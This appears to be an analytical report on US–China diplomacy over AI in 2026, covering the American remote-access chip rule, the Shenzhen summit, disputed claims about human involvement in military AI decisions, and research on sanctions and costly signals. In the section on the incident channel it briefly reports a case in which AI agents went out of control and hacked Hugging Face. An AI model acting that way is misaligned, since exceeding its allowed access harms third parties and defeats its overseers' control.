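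The incident channel is useful only after something has gone wrong, so Abiri (2026) argued in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, a commentary for the Chinese magazine Caixin, that the two governments should next discuss what developers must do before releasing a powerful system. Abiri thought an idea that had become American policy was an obstacle. The American testing process is voluntary, so Bessent could offer to compare methods but had no American requirement to present as a model.

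Bessent told the same audience to "harbor no illusions about the differences" between the two countries. China's ambassador, Xie Feng, also spoke at the dinner. In Phoenix TV's account, *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能* (2026), Xie called for cooperation and careful handling of disagreements but did not take up the offer on testing. Two days later, a China Daily editorial welcomed the AI talks and accused Washington of contradicting itself by promoting cooperation while restricting high-tech exports to China. Washington added to those restrictions four days after the editorial.

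### How the remote-access rule works

Earlier American chip rules mainly controlled where chips could go. A Chinese company could still rent the same chips in Malaysia, send its data there over the internet and bring home a trained model. According to Sputnik, Chinese companies had been training models this way in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil.

The new Commerce Department rule is meant to stop this by controlling the chips that the data centres need. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that anyone who exports or transfers advanced AI chips, anywhere in the world, now needs a licence if they know that the chips will go into a data centre that supplies "significant" computing power to certain companies. These are companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in China, Macau or another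 country under an American arms embargo.

The rule measures computing power by adding up the chips' scores on the scale from the 2023 chip rule, and it sets the limit at 12 million. An H200 scores about 15,800, so a data centre could rent about 760 of them to a Chinese company before reaching the limit. Companies train the largest models on many thousands of chips, so the rule covers that work but not smaller jobs.

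The rule counts data centres together if they are networked to share work and data, so operators cannot avoid the limit by dividing work between sites. The rule also applies when an operator buys chips for other customers and later uses them to serve Chinese customers.

A separate provision requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, with an exception for qualifying American companies. Sending these chips to a locally owned data centre in Malaysia would therefore require a licence even if the data centre had no Chinese customers. The rule also makes it harder for chip factories to treat a design from an unapproved company as exempt from the controls.

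The rule loosened American policy in one respect, by formally repealing most of a worldwide licensing system that the Biden administration had issued in January 2025. The repealed parts included controls on exporting AI model weights, the numbers that training produces. The repeal changed little in practice because the Trump administration had said in May 2025 that it would not enforce the system.

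The rule took effect on 19 November, the day the presidents met. Data centres that were already supplying significant power to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence, or they may "face future export restrictions". Sputnik reports that officials will review applications case by case, which leaves them free to be strict or generous. The rule is interim, so the department is accepting public comments until 19 January and could still revise it.

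### Why it came three days before the meeting

The department filed the rule for publication on Monday 16 November. It came closer to a leaders' meeting than any other American chip rule in these cases. The 2023 rule came 29 days before the Woodside meeting, and the half-ownership rule came 31 days before the Busan meeting.

*BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) comes from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's own export-control office, but oddly says that the Treasury and the National Security Council ordered and wrote the rule. Bessent, who runs the Treasury and leads the American side of the AI Dialogue, was therefore well placed to trade the rule for something. Its 90-day deadline and case-by-case licences would have made a trade easy to arrange.

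There is no sign that he tried. After returning from Shenzhen, he listed the rule among the restrictions that were properly in place, telling CNBC that "the remote access has been curtailed". On 24 November the Caixin website reported that Washington had added Megaspeed and other Southeast Asian companies to an export blacklist, including one linked to China's Alibaba. If Washington had imposed the rule as a bargaining chip, it would have had little reason to add to it five days after the meeting.

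Domestic politics explains the date better. Before the announcement, The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* reported that the rule could help the Commerce Department answer its critics. The scandal over Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive until he resigned that month, had drawn attention to Chinese access to American chips. Morrison Foerster notes that people expected Congress to scrutinize the administration's record. The scandal had also exposed differences over chip restrictions between Bessent and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, though Bessent played them down. Those differences may be why the department credited the Treasury with the rule.

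Bessent saw no contradiction between the rule and his offer of talks. He told CNBC that a lead for American laboratories was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that were being used in cyberattacks. On that view, limiting Chinese computing power is itself a safety measure. Beijing sees the limits as a reason to doubt that Washington wants any cooperation. The two governments can hold these positions indefinitely and still share information about tests.

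### Beijing's response and its own moves

China's commerce ministry replied on 17 November that Washington had "abused export controls" and departed from the consensus the two presidents had reached. According to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026), it threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted, but it specified no measure or date. On the same day, according to Sputnik, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called the rule economic coercion.

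The appeal to the presidents' consensus probably refers to "constructive strategic stability", which Wang Yi defined in May in terms broad enough to cover chip limits. The American texts contained no promise of restraint on chips, so Washington could answer that it had broken no commitment.

Beijing did not let the dispute disturb the visit. On 18 November, a day after the threat, Xi met Trump at the airport, the first time he had done so for a foreign leader since taking power in 2012 (Ng 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). The Chinese account of the next day's meeting does not mention chips or export controls, although Xi had criticised American technology restrictions to Biden in person at Woodside and Lima.

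China's other moves in these weeks were diplomatic. It ratified the treaty for its AI organisation on 6 November, and Xi called for closer cooperation on AI in a speech to business leaders at the APEC summit. Both steps fitted China's role as host and put no direct pressure on Washington.

### An hour in Shenzhen

The presidents met for about an hour on 19 November. They had to cover trade, farm purchases, Iran, Taiwan and AI through interpreters, so they can have spent only a few minutes on each. George Chen of the consultancy The Asia Group told Ng that farm trade was much easier to advance than AI or chip controls, and that both sides might want to start with something easy.

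Afterwards Trump told NBC that he and Xi had discussed superintelligence and thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails". He said they had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The exact words are uncertain because the article's quotations were probably translated into another language and then back into English. The article converts its figures into yen, and it quotes Trump as telling Xi that China has "limitless demand" for farm goods, where Ng quotes him as saying "insatiable appetite".

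Even a vague endorsement of guardrails was a change for Trump. On the morning of the September summit, he wrote that he wanted to leave superintelligence as it was and added, "That is China's position also", according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). But Xi called for human control of AI later that day, and The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) contrasted the two presidents' positions in its headline. Trump's September description of China's position was therefore doubtful at best, which is a reason for caution about his claim in November that Xi agreed with him.

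Trump also said on 19 November that he opposed strong regulation meant to control and suppress the technology, and would not allow it. The two remarks are compatible if "minimum guardrails" means very little, but harder to reconcile if it means limits that developers must obey. The United States already had voluntary tests before release and a promised channel for reporting incidents, and Trump could call those guardrails without regulating any company. Since the presidents did not discuss a definition, the guardrails remark committed neither of them to anything, and Trump could drop it without consequence. It may still help American officials raise the subject with their Chinese counterparts.

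### Humans in military decisions

On 20 November Bessent told CNBC more specifically that the presidents had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and called this one of the trip's main achievements, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). If Bessent is right, the agreement would go well beyond the Lima statement, which covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. It would also contradict the expectation of McGuire, the former White House official, that neither military would accept such a limit on anything else.

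But Bessent described the agreement in three ways during one interview, and they differ in scope.

| Bessent's wording | A drone striking one vehicle | Starting a large attack | Choosing targets once the attack is under way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans involved in "any military decisions that SI makes" | Human involved | Human involved | Human involved |
| AI not "autonomous for major military actions" | Probably no rule | Human involved | Unclear |
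| "No major military operation" launched without a human | No rule | Human involved | No rule |

The first version would affect weapons that both countries are developing, while the third would affect almost nothing, because no government is likely to let a computer start a war. Bessent used the word "major" in two of the three versions, so the narrower meaning is more likely.

Involvement is also a weaker standard than the "human control" in the Lima statement. An officer who spends twenty seconds approving a computer's list of targets is involved in the decision, but may have no real way to judge it. Neither Bessent nor Trump explained how much a person would have to know or do.

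### What the Chinese account confirms

The Chinese readout, published by Xinhua and reproduced in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), does not directly support either claim, since it mentions neither guardrails nor military decisions. It says that Xi wanted the two countries to coordinate against AI's security risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". This was Xi's proposal, in nearly the words he had used at the White House in September, and the readout does not record Trump's agreement to it. Caixin, in a Chinese headline, also described this as something the two countries "should" do.

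In the same readout, Trump calls for more cooperation on farm products, energy and "super intelligence". Xinhua used Trump's term for the technology when reporting his words and "AI" when reporting Xi's. The only new agreement in the text is to draw up an action plan for the "constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability".

The American record is thinner. The White House does not appear to have published a fact sheet on Shenzhen, as it did after the three earlier Trump–Xi meetings. Its 19 November release, *ICYMI* (2026), promotes an interview Trump gave Fox News from Shenzhen. Both American claims about what the presidents agreed on AI therefore rest on television interviews, and no written version of either has been found.

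An agreement can be real even if the readouts omit it. In May both governments left the AI talks out of their main texts, and the talks still took place. But a Chinese spokesman confirmed the May agreement within four days, and no comparable Chinese confirmation of the Shenzhen claims has come to light. Most likely, Xi repeated his general line about human control, Trump agreed or did not object, and Bessent reported the exchange as a military commitment. Beijing's silence is not a denial either, since Beijing could accept at least the narrow version of Bessent's account without changing any plan.

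### The missing November exchange

It is unclear whether the AI Dialogue held its promised exchange in November. There is no public record of a session, its participants or any result.

| Date | What officials or the press said about the dialogue |
|---|---|
| 20 September | Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng discuss AI in New York |
| 24 September | China's commerce ministry calls this the first AI dialogue under the trade consultations |
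| 26 September | Xinhua says the next round will take place in November |
| 10 November | Bessent says the Shenzhen meeting will advance the dialogue |
| 17 November | EconoTimes finds that neither government has announced a date |
| 6 December | Still no public record of a November session |

Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry promised "close communication" with Washington on follow-up work after New York. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) refers to "the next round", which also shows that Beijing counted the September talks as the first round. So the dialogue has one confirmed meeting, and its eight hours also covered tariffs and the trade truce.

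Officials may well have talked about AI in Shenzhen. Bessent was there, and Phoenix TV had reported that he planned to make superintelligence a main subject of his talks with the Chinese side during the summit. The two governments could count such a conversation, or the presidents' few minutes on AI, as the promised exchange, but neither has announced that it does. If no exchange took place, both governments missed a date they had published two months earlier.

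The new Board of Trade, which the same two governments agreed in May to set up, was also due to start work. It first met by video on 13 November. China's commerce ministry announced the meeting six days later and said that a working group on agriculture would meet soon. Since the two governments can put a meeting on record when they want to, the lack of any statement about the AI exchange suggests that it was informal or did not happen.

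The incident channel had not visibly advanced either. On 17 November, EconoTimes reported finding no public statement of who would staff it, which incidents officials would have to report, or what should follow an alert. It cited Christopher LaRoche, who warned in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that without shared criteria one government could mistake a technical failure for an attack. Bessent had given an example of the difficulty in September, when he blamed OpenAI's management for an incident in which AI agents went out of control and hacked Hugging Face. Both companies are American, and nothing published so far indicates whether Washington would have to tell Beijing about such a case.

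### What is left for Miami

Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami on 14–15 December. Most of the known unfinished business concerns trade. The two governments still have to settle tariff cuts on about $30 billion of goods in each direction and decide whether to extend the trade truce again. BigGo Finance reports that the presidents agreed in Shenzhen to maintain the truce, but Reuters, in an article carried by AsiaOne, says the truce's future appears to depend on the Miami meeting. The Reuters account is safer, because Bessent described a "robust discussion" of trade but gave no specific result.

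| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 14–15 December 2026 | G20 summit in Miami |
| 10 January 2027 | Trade truce expires |
| 19 January 2027 | Public comments on the remote-access rule close |
| 17 February 2027 | Existing data centres with large Chinese customers need licences |

These dates give Beijing several weeks after Miami to seek changes to the remote-access rule. It could try to link those changes to the truce or to rare earths, as it did with the half-ownership rule in 2025. Washington may find it harder to concede this time, because the rule was a response to critics at home and Republican losses in the November elections will bring in a Congress less friendly to Trump. Bessent said he was approaching Miami with "a very realistic point of view".

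Neither government has announced an AI agenda for the meeting. Officials could still take easy steps there, such as setting a date for the dialogue or naming the offices at each end of the incident channel. The action plan agreed in Shenzhen might also include a passage on AI, though neither government has said when the plan will be ready. If both governments' accounts of Miami include a sentence on humans in military decisions, that will be the first good evidence that Bessent was describing an agreement both sides recognise.

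## What the moves before the meetings achieved

The table lists the main moves in the eight weeks before each of the seven completed meetings. Seven is enough for comparison but far too few for statistical analysis. The entries on cost and reversal are judgements, since neither government publishes what its measures cost it or what it would accept in return for dropping them.

| Meeting | Main moves beforehand | Cost to the mover, and ease of reversal | Summit text on AI | What changed afterwards |
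|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington, September 2015 | US: threat of sanctions. China: senior security delegation | Low for both. Washington could drop the threat at any time | None. A promise on commercial cyber theft | Regular talks until 2016, then renewed American accusations in 2018 |
| Woodside, November 2023 | US: wider chip rule. China: global AI initiative | US: high, in lost sales. Easy to reverse in law, but Biden kept it. China: almost none | Talks on AI, described differently by each side | One meeting, in Geneva |
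| Lima, November 2024 | US: policy on AI and nuclear launches, and a rule on investment. China: no major move | US: low for the policy, moderate for the rule | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | No further talks under Biden. New controls by both sides in December |
| Busan, October 2025 | US: half-ownership rule. China: rare-earth rules | Potentially high for both. Each could suspend its rules by notice | None | Both suspended their rules. Washington allowed H200 sales in December |
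| Beijing, May 2026 | US: accusations of copying models. China: block on Meta's purchase of Manus | US: low. China: moderate, because it deters foreign investors, and awkward to reverse | None in the main texts. China announced AI talks later | Talks began in September |
| Washington, September 2026 | US: accusations against six companies. China: drone controls and a review of an American security firm | Low for both, and easy to reverse | AI Dialogue and incident channel | No announced session and no sign of a working channel by 6 December |
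| Shenzhen, November 2026 | US: remote-access rule. China: ratification of its AI organisation's treaty | US: lost chip sales. Easy to revise in law, hard in Congress. China: low, but embarrassing to undo | No joint text | Washington restricted more companies |

The nuclear sentence and the incident channel, the best texts on AI, both followed fairly mild moves. The heaviest exchange of restrictions, before Busan, ended in a trade deal that left out AI safety. Pressure of that kind seems to have won little except relief from other pressure.

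### Moves made to win a concession

A government that wants a concession would normally let the other side know what it wants, delay the damage until after the meeting, and withdraw the measure once it gets the concession. China's rare-earth rules of October 2025 fit this pattern well. Beijing set the broadest of them to take effect a month after the presidents met in Busan, and suspended them all about a week after the meeting. The American threat of 2015 also fits, because officials named the conduct they objected to and held off once the two sides had a text.

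The half-ownership rule is harder to classify. Washington eventually traded it away, but had put it into effect immediately and without attaching a demand. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Adopts ‘50% Rule’* (2025), a law firm's note published the next day, called it "long-awaited", which suggests that officials had wanted it for some time. A government can evidently adopt a rule for its own sake and discover a few weeks later that it could be traded for something, so the trade is weak evidence of why the government wrote the rule.

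None of the other major restrictions fits this pattern. Washington kept the 2023 chip rule and added to the remote-access rule after Shenzhen, and Beijing did not offer to let Meta keep Manus.

### Moves made to raise a subject

A move meant to put a subject on the agenda succeeds if the subject comes up in the later talks, in roughly the terms wanted by the side that made the move. Cyber theft in 2015 is the clearest success. The clearest failure is the accusations of copying American models, which Washington made before two summits in 2026 but neither government mentioned in its published results.

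The Beijing summit did open a new subject, but Anthropic's Mythos model is a better explanation for that than anything either government announced. In *Beyond Taiwan, a ‘Decent Peace’ at the Trump-Xi Summit* (2026), Michael Froman, president of the Council on Foreign Relations, called the new AI talks worthy but noted that they did not seem to cover China's military or cyber use of AI, which remained a great concern.

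China has had a similar experience with human control of AI. One president can easily raise a subject, but the other has to want to discuss it. Xi raised human control at both of the autumn meetings, and on the day of the Shenzhen meeting Euronews still ran the headline *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

### Moves made for audiences at home

Some moves are meant to answer critics at home who think a president is about to give too much away. In such cases, one would expect those critics to have applied pressure beforehand, and the measure to stay in place whatever the other side offers.

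The remote-access rule of November 2026 is the best example. The House had already passed a bill on the same subject, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), and the scandal over Nvidia's chief executive made inaction embarrassing. *Scoop* (Caputo and Curi, 2026) draws on six senior sources to describe the dispute inside the administration. Three times, in May, in August and on 5 November, Trump approved action against companies suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Each time, the sources said, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick delayed it. At the November meeting he warned that the controls would "start a trade war with China", and the other officials present replied that China was already doing what he feared. The Commerce Department denied that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had confronted Lutnick, and did not immediately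 comment on the rest.

The remote-access rule followed eleven days after that third approval. Washington did not restrict Megaspeed, the company at the centre of the affair, until after Trump had left Shenzhen. So three summits passed before Washington took the action that Trump had first approved in May. Trump suggested on 16 November that Lutnick might have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China. If that is right, diplomacy delayed the measures until domestic politics led Washington to impose them.

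The accusations of copying may belong here too, since they showed that the government was listening to American AI companies, which had been complaining for months.

### Coincidence, and the moves that governments hold back

The eight weeks before a meeting made up 15 per cent of the calendar when the presidents met once a year, compared with more than half in 2026. A chip rule just before a summit is therefore much less surprising than it was in 2023. Rules also take a long time to write. The 2023 chip rule was an annual update, the investment rule issued before Lima implemented a fourteen-month-old order, and lawyers had been expecting the half-ownership rule. Four of the seven meetings took place alongside APEC, which falls in the autumn, so a rule issued in autumn will often come close to a meeting.

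Washington also acted on AI chips outside the run-up to summits, which suggests that summits did not attract these measures. It first restricted the H20 in April 2025, half a year before Busan. It eased the rules for the H200 on 15 January 2026, in a regulation that Baker McKenzie describes as requiring independent testing in the United States and safeguards on remote access. On 31 May 2026, sixteen days after Trump's talks in Beijing ended, the Commerce Department reminded exporters that Chinese-owned companies need licences for advanced chips even when they are based outside China. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* traces that requirement to November 2023.

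There is also good evidence that summits prevent moves. In February 2026 the Trump administration shelved several measures against Chinese technology because the Beijing visit was approaching, according to The Standard's *US China trade detente fuels mothballing of key China tech curbs*. They included a ban on China Telecom's American operations and proposed bans on TP-Link's routers and on Chinese electric trucks and buses. The measure closest to AI would have restricted sales of Chinese hardware to American data centres, and Semafor's *Trump administration holds off on China tech curbs* (2026) also mentions it. The public learned of these decisions only because officials talked to reporters, so there may well be others.

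The four explanations therefore cover different cases. Bargaining for a concession explains the 2015 threat and China's October 2025 rules, while domestic pressure explains much of what happened in November 2026. Coincidence accounts for the dates of most other American rules. The wish to raise a subject explains very little after 2015. The apparent cluster of moves before summits may be partly an illusion, since observers look hardest for moves just before the presidents meet and seldom learn of those that officials shelve.

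### Research on threatened sanctions

Political scientists have studied economic threats across far more than seven cases. *Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions 1945–2005* (Morgan, Bapat and Kobayashi, 2014) covers 1,412 cases in which one or more governments threatened or imposed sanctions on another. Research assistants searched newspapers and reference works, summarized each case, and coded the demand, the threat, the costs and the outcome. Governments imposed sanctions in 845 cases and only threatened them in the other 567.

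The success rate depends heavily on how it is defined. The target gave in, at least partly, in 384 cases, or 27 per cent of the total. Also counting negotiated settlements raises the figure to 576 cases, or 41 per cent. Excluding the 388 cases that were unfinished or had no known outcome raises the rate to 56 per cent.

Of the 576 successes, 262 came at the threat stage. Assuming that senders imposed nothing once a threat had worked, threats alone succeeded in 262 of 567 cases (46 per cent) and imposed sanctions in 314 of 845 (37 per cent). The higher rate does not mean that threats are the better tool, because targets that mind sanctions enough to give in will often do so before the sanctions start, which leaves the more stubborn targets among the cases where sanctions were imposed.

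*Success of Economic Sanctions Threats* tested what makes threats work, using the same data plus records of alliances and scores for how democratic each country was. Threats became much more effective as the expected cost to the target rose. They also did better relative to imposed sanctions when there was less uncertainty between the two governments and when backing down would do the sender's leader more political harm at home.

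The first of these results matches the record on chips and magnets. Beijing's rare-earth rules threatened to stop factories and drew a quick response. The H20 chip gave Washington little to bargain with, since Beijing was soon discouraging its own companies from buying it. China is not a democracy, so the success of its threat suggests that the harm to the target can matter more than what a leader would lose by backing down.

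The rest of the research applies less well here. China was the target in only 3.2 per cent of the cases, or about 45, and the data stop in 2005, when its economy was much smaller. Morgan and colleagues also count a measure only if the sender wants to change the target's policy. The 2015 threat would qualify, but a chip rule meant only to keep computing power out of China would not, because Beijing could do nothing to satisfy it. The dataset also records whether a target gave in, which is a lower standard than whether it kept its word. By that standard, the 2015 promise was a success however one interprets FireEye's count of intrusions.

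Sanctions imposed by several governments together succeeded in 51 per cent of cases with known outcomes, compared with 31 per cent for those imposed by a single government. The United States needs Dutch and Japanese cooperation to restrict chipmaking machines, and probably gains credibility when those governments cooperate. It had no such partners for the half-ownership rule.

### Research on leaders who back down

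Tying hands works only if leaders lose support at home when they retreat. Michael Tomz of Stanford University tested whether they do in *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* (2007), using an experiment in surveys of American adults. Everyone read about a country that had invaded its neighbour. In one version the president stayed out from the start, and in the other the president threatened to push the invader back and then did nothing. The invasion succeeded in both, so any difference in opinion came from the broken threat.

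Disapproval was about 16 percentage points higher when the president had made the threat. The penalty grew with the level of escalation and was larger among people active in politics. *The Generalizability of IR Experiments beyond the United States* repeated this experiment and three others in seven democracies and found that the results generally held.

Most voters would probably care much less about a suspended rule on subsidiaries than about a threat of war, since the penalty for backing down grew with escalation. But the finding about politically active people fits the dispute over chips well. Most of those who objected to Trump's concessions on chips were members of Congress, former officials and policy groups, and they have responded with bills to limit what he can concede. *Is There a Trump Effect?* notes that earlier studies consistently found disapproval, across party lines, of leaders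 who back down. Xi faces no voters, though he may worry about how party elites and nationalists would see a retreat.

Summit texts mostly contain promises of cooperation or restraint rather than threats. *Commitment and Consistency in Audience Costs Theory* adapted Tomz's experiment to test a president who promises to stay out of a conflict and then joins it. The president lost support, but less than for abandoning a threat. A promise to keep humans involved in military decisions would therefore constrain a president only weakly. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a leader at all for breaking a promise to an adversary if the United States seemed to benefit.

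### Research on costly signals in AI

Work on costly signals in AI is still mostly theoretical. CSET applied the idea to military AI, to AI that respects civil liberties, and to private companies' release of language models. Besides sunk costs and tied hands, it describes "installment costs", which a government keeps incurring over time. Its examples include long-term verification of AI systems and tools for accounting for chip use in data centres. By that measure, the summits have produced very few costly signals of cooperation. Attending a dialogue takes some officials' time, but neither government has agreed to let the other check anything.

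Patell and Guest consider the harder problem of how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. Using formal models, which they do not test, they argue that ordinary signals fail if the expected gain is large enough, because an aggressive government would accept the sacrifice now and break its word once it had the advantage. A promise would be convincing only if breaking it would hurt the government more than the advantage would help it. They suggest that measures making the harmful act difficult or impossible would be more convincing, though many of these depend on technology that does not exist. They also think modest signals may help when a rival is merely unsure of American intentions.

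The argument applies only partly to chips and distillation, because the stakes there are smaller. It applies more directly to promises about human control, which each government would be most tempted to break when AI gave it a decisive military advantage.

Both works also point out that companies send signals too, a complication that older research on troops and treaties could largely ignore. Patell and Guest cite a finding that Chinese military researchers treated the abilities of Google DeepMind, a private laboratory, as an extension of American state power. Beijing may likewise interpret an accusation by Anthropic, or the release of a powerful model, as a message from Washington when no official planned one.

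### When the other side sees only hostility

A restriction can win a concession only if the other government believes that conceding will end the restriction. If Beijing concludes that Washington intends to hold China back whatever Beijing does, it gains nothing by conceding and has good reason to build its own chips.

People seem inclined to draw that conclusion. *Quick on the Draw* describes a survey experiment in which a representative sample of Americans read about another country moving its troops. Respondents took the mobilisation of a small part of an army as real evidence of hostility, but did not take the withdrawal of even a large part as evidence of goodwill. If Chinese officials think the same way, a new chip rule will damage trust more than an equally large relaxation can restore it. Beijing's responses fit this pattern. It answered the half-ownership rule within ten days, but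 held back purchases of the H200, a chip that Washington had decided to allow. However, a government without this bias would have done the same if it wanted to protect its own chipmakers.

Frequent changes can have a similar effect on companies. Just Security argued in December 2025 that Washington's reversals on the H20 and H200 were pushing customers towards Chinese suppliers. A company planning a data centre wants chips it can still buy in three years, so a relaxation that might end next spring is of little use to it.

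### When the other side waits for a better price

The opposite mistake is to lift restrictions so readily that nobody takes the next one seriously. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a restriction would do China 10 units of harm if it lasted. If Beijing thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that it will last, it should be willing to give up to 9 units to have it removed. If earlier restrictions were lifted within months and Beijing now puts the chance at 40 per cent, it should offer no more than 4.

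Critics feared this after the revenue-sharing deal with Nvidia and AMD in August 2025. Raja Krishnamoorthi, the senior Democrat on the House China committee, said the deal signalled to China that American security principles were "negotiable for the right fee", Fortune (2025) reported. Chatham House's *Trump's AI chip deal with Nvidia and AMD sets a dangerous precedent* (2025) argued that the damage to American credibility and leverage mattered more than the chips themselves. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said in The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025) that strong chip controls "should not be up for negotiation".

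Granting relief for nothing is worse than trading it for concessions. A government that always demands something in return keeps its leverage, because the other side gains nothing by waiting. With the Nvidia chips, much of the payment came from American companies or from tariffs, and Beijing is not known to have given anything for the H200. Beijing may have concluded that lobbying and patience would bring relief without concessions. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* draws another lesson from the H20, that Chinese pressure through raw materials and antitrust investigations works, which gives Beijing a reason to prepare more of it.

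T. Clifton Morgan, who led the work on the sanctions data, told The New York Times (2022) that enforcing sanctions can make later threats more believable even when the sanctions fail. Suspending a rule after six weeks presumably makes later threats less believable. But Beijing did not dismiss US measures entirely. Three months after the H20 deal, it still gave up its rare-earth rules to get rid of the half-ownership rule. Beijing may have responded mildly to the remote-access rule because it now expects such measures not to last, or only because it did not want to spoil a summit it was hosting.

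Avoiding one of these failures tends to make the other more likely, because a rule that is easy to trade away looks less hostile but also less durable. The usual solution is to state in advance what would end a restriction and to accept nothing less. Among the cases here, Washington came closest to doing this in 2015, when it objected to a specific kind of theft, but it has never attached such a condition to the chip rules.

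### Whether repeated bargaining builds a routine

Froman, who attended several earlier US–China summits, believes there is "no more valuable asset than a leader's time and engagement". On this more hopeful view, each exchange of restrictions matters less than the habit of settling such disputes. Theory partly supports this. Patell and Guest note that governments usually hold each other to their promises through repeated dealings, and presidents who expect to meet again in a few weeks have more to lose by cheating than those who may never meet again.

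The Busan suspensions are the best evidence for this. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) set the American suspension to end after a year unless Washington extended it, so the two sides had to return to the subject or lose what they had gained. They extended the truce, and by November 2026 they could also meet without needing a deal each time. AsiaOne reported that American officials had said before the Shenzhen trip that it would produce no announcement on tariff cuts. The lack of one caused no visible trouble.

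The two countries have much less of a routine for AI. In the Chinese account of Shenzhen that Xiong reproduces, Xi says cooperation on drugs, the return of illegal immigrants and telephone fraud has already "yielded positive results", but on AI he says only what the two countries should do. Bessent told CNBC that competition over AI would not affect the understanding on military decisions. A routine needs that kind of separation, but the AI Dialogue has only one confirmed session.

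The habit also depends on just four people, the two presidents, Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng, so a resignation or an election could end it. Regular meetings between the officials who test models or would answer the incident channel would be more durable. They would also let the two governments keep talking about AI accidents while a dispute over chips remained unsettled, as the one over remote access probably will for some months.

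## How the summit texts differ from binding agreements

Officials who answered an AI incident line would need to know which events to report, how soon, and to whom. None of the AI texts from the leaders' meetings covers these points, although American and Soviet negotiators settled most of them for nuclear accidents in 1971. The older agreements were also legally binding, unlike the summit texts, but a text can be very detailed without being binding. A treaty can also require almost nothing. For example, China's AI organisation is based on a treaty that limits no AI model.

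### Obligation, precision and delegation

In *The Concept of Legalization*, Abbott, Keohane and colleagues (2000) rate international commitments on three scales. Obligation is how far the parties are legally bound. Precision is how clearly the text defines the conduct it requires or forbids. Delegation is how much authority the parties give a third party, such as a court, to interpret the rules, apply them or settle disputes.

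A text can score high on one scale and low on another. In the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, governments from both sides of the Cold War made promises about borders, military exercises and human rights. They stated that the act was not legally binding, but parts of it were quite specific. In the table, the scores for the first three texts are judgements based on the indicators Abbott and colleagues propose, and the other scores are Abbott and colleagues' own.

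| Text | Obligation | Precision | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lima sentence on nuclear weapons, 2024 | Low | Low to moderate | None |
| AI incident channel, September 2026 | Low | Low | None |
| "Minimum guardrails" remark, November 2026 | None | None | None |
| Helsinki Final Act, 1975 | None | Moderate | Little |
| US–Soviet arms control treaties | High | High | Low |
| World trade rules on intellectual property | High | High | High |

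The Lima sentence is the most precise of the three. A president who let a computer decide on a nuclear launch would plainly contradict it, but in less extreme cases nobody could say how much human involvement amounts to "control". Outsiders can tell whether the incident channel exists, but the governments set no date for opening it, so they can delay for years without breaking their word. Trump's remark about guardrails is at the bottom of the precision scale because it is impossible to determine whether anyone has complied with it.

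Vague wording is a bigger problem in a summit text than in a domestic law because there is usually no judge to interpret it. A law against reckless driving can work well without listing every reckless act, because judges decide each case and their decisions gradually make the rule clearer. With a summit text, the government whose conduct is in question usually interprets the wording for itself.

The delegation scale is less useful for arms control. US–Soviet treaties score low on it because no court could rule on them, but each side monitored the other with satellites and, later, inspectors. The United States and China are also unlikely to let a court rule on their AI laboratories, so whether they can check on each other matters more.

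### What makes a promise binding

Under international law, a text is binding if the parties intended it to be, whatever they call it. In 1994 the International Court of Justice held that Qatar and Bahrain had made a binding agreement in the signed minutes of a meeting, although Bahrain's foreign minister said he had never intended to make one. Lawyers look for signs of intention such as the word "shall", signatures, a clause on when the text takes effect, and registration with the United Nations. Under the US State Department's manual, very general promises with no criteria for performance are a sign that the parties did not intend to be bound.

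By these standards, the summit texts on AI are political commitments. Each government published its own list of results, and no signed joint text has appeared. In Lima, the presidents affirmed a "need", which expresses a shared opinion. The September promise of an incident channel is closer to legal language because both governments wrote that they "agree" or "agreed" to establish it. But a single verb in two separate press documents is weak evidence that they intended to be bound.

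If a government breaks a binding agreement, the injured government can make a legal claim without showing that the breach was deliberate. It can demand compensation or an apology, or suspend an obligation of similar value that it owes in return. If China automated its launch decisions, Washington could accuse Beijing of breaking its word but could make no legal claim based on the Lima sentence. Abbott and colleagues leave open whether this difference changes what governments do, though they think governments' care over wording suggests that it does.

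Most arms control treaties, though binding, let a government withdraw if it decides for itself that "extraordinary events" have endangered its supreme interests. A treaty might therefore not stop a country that believed it was about to win a decisive lead in AI, but the country would usually have to announce its withdrawal first, which would give its rival some warning.

### What Washington must tell Congress

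American presidents make many non-binding deals, and until recently Congress had no general right to see them. The Case-Zablocki Act of 1972 required the State Department to send Congress the text of binding agreements that had not gone to the Senate as treaties, and in 2022 Congress extended it to some non-binding texts. The Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments* (2026) explains how the extended law works.

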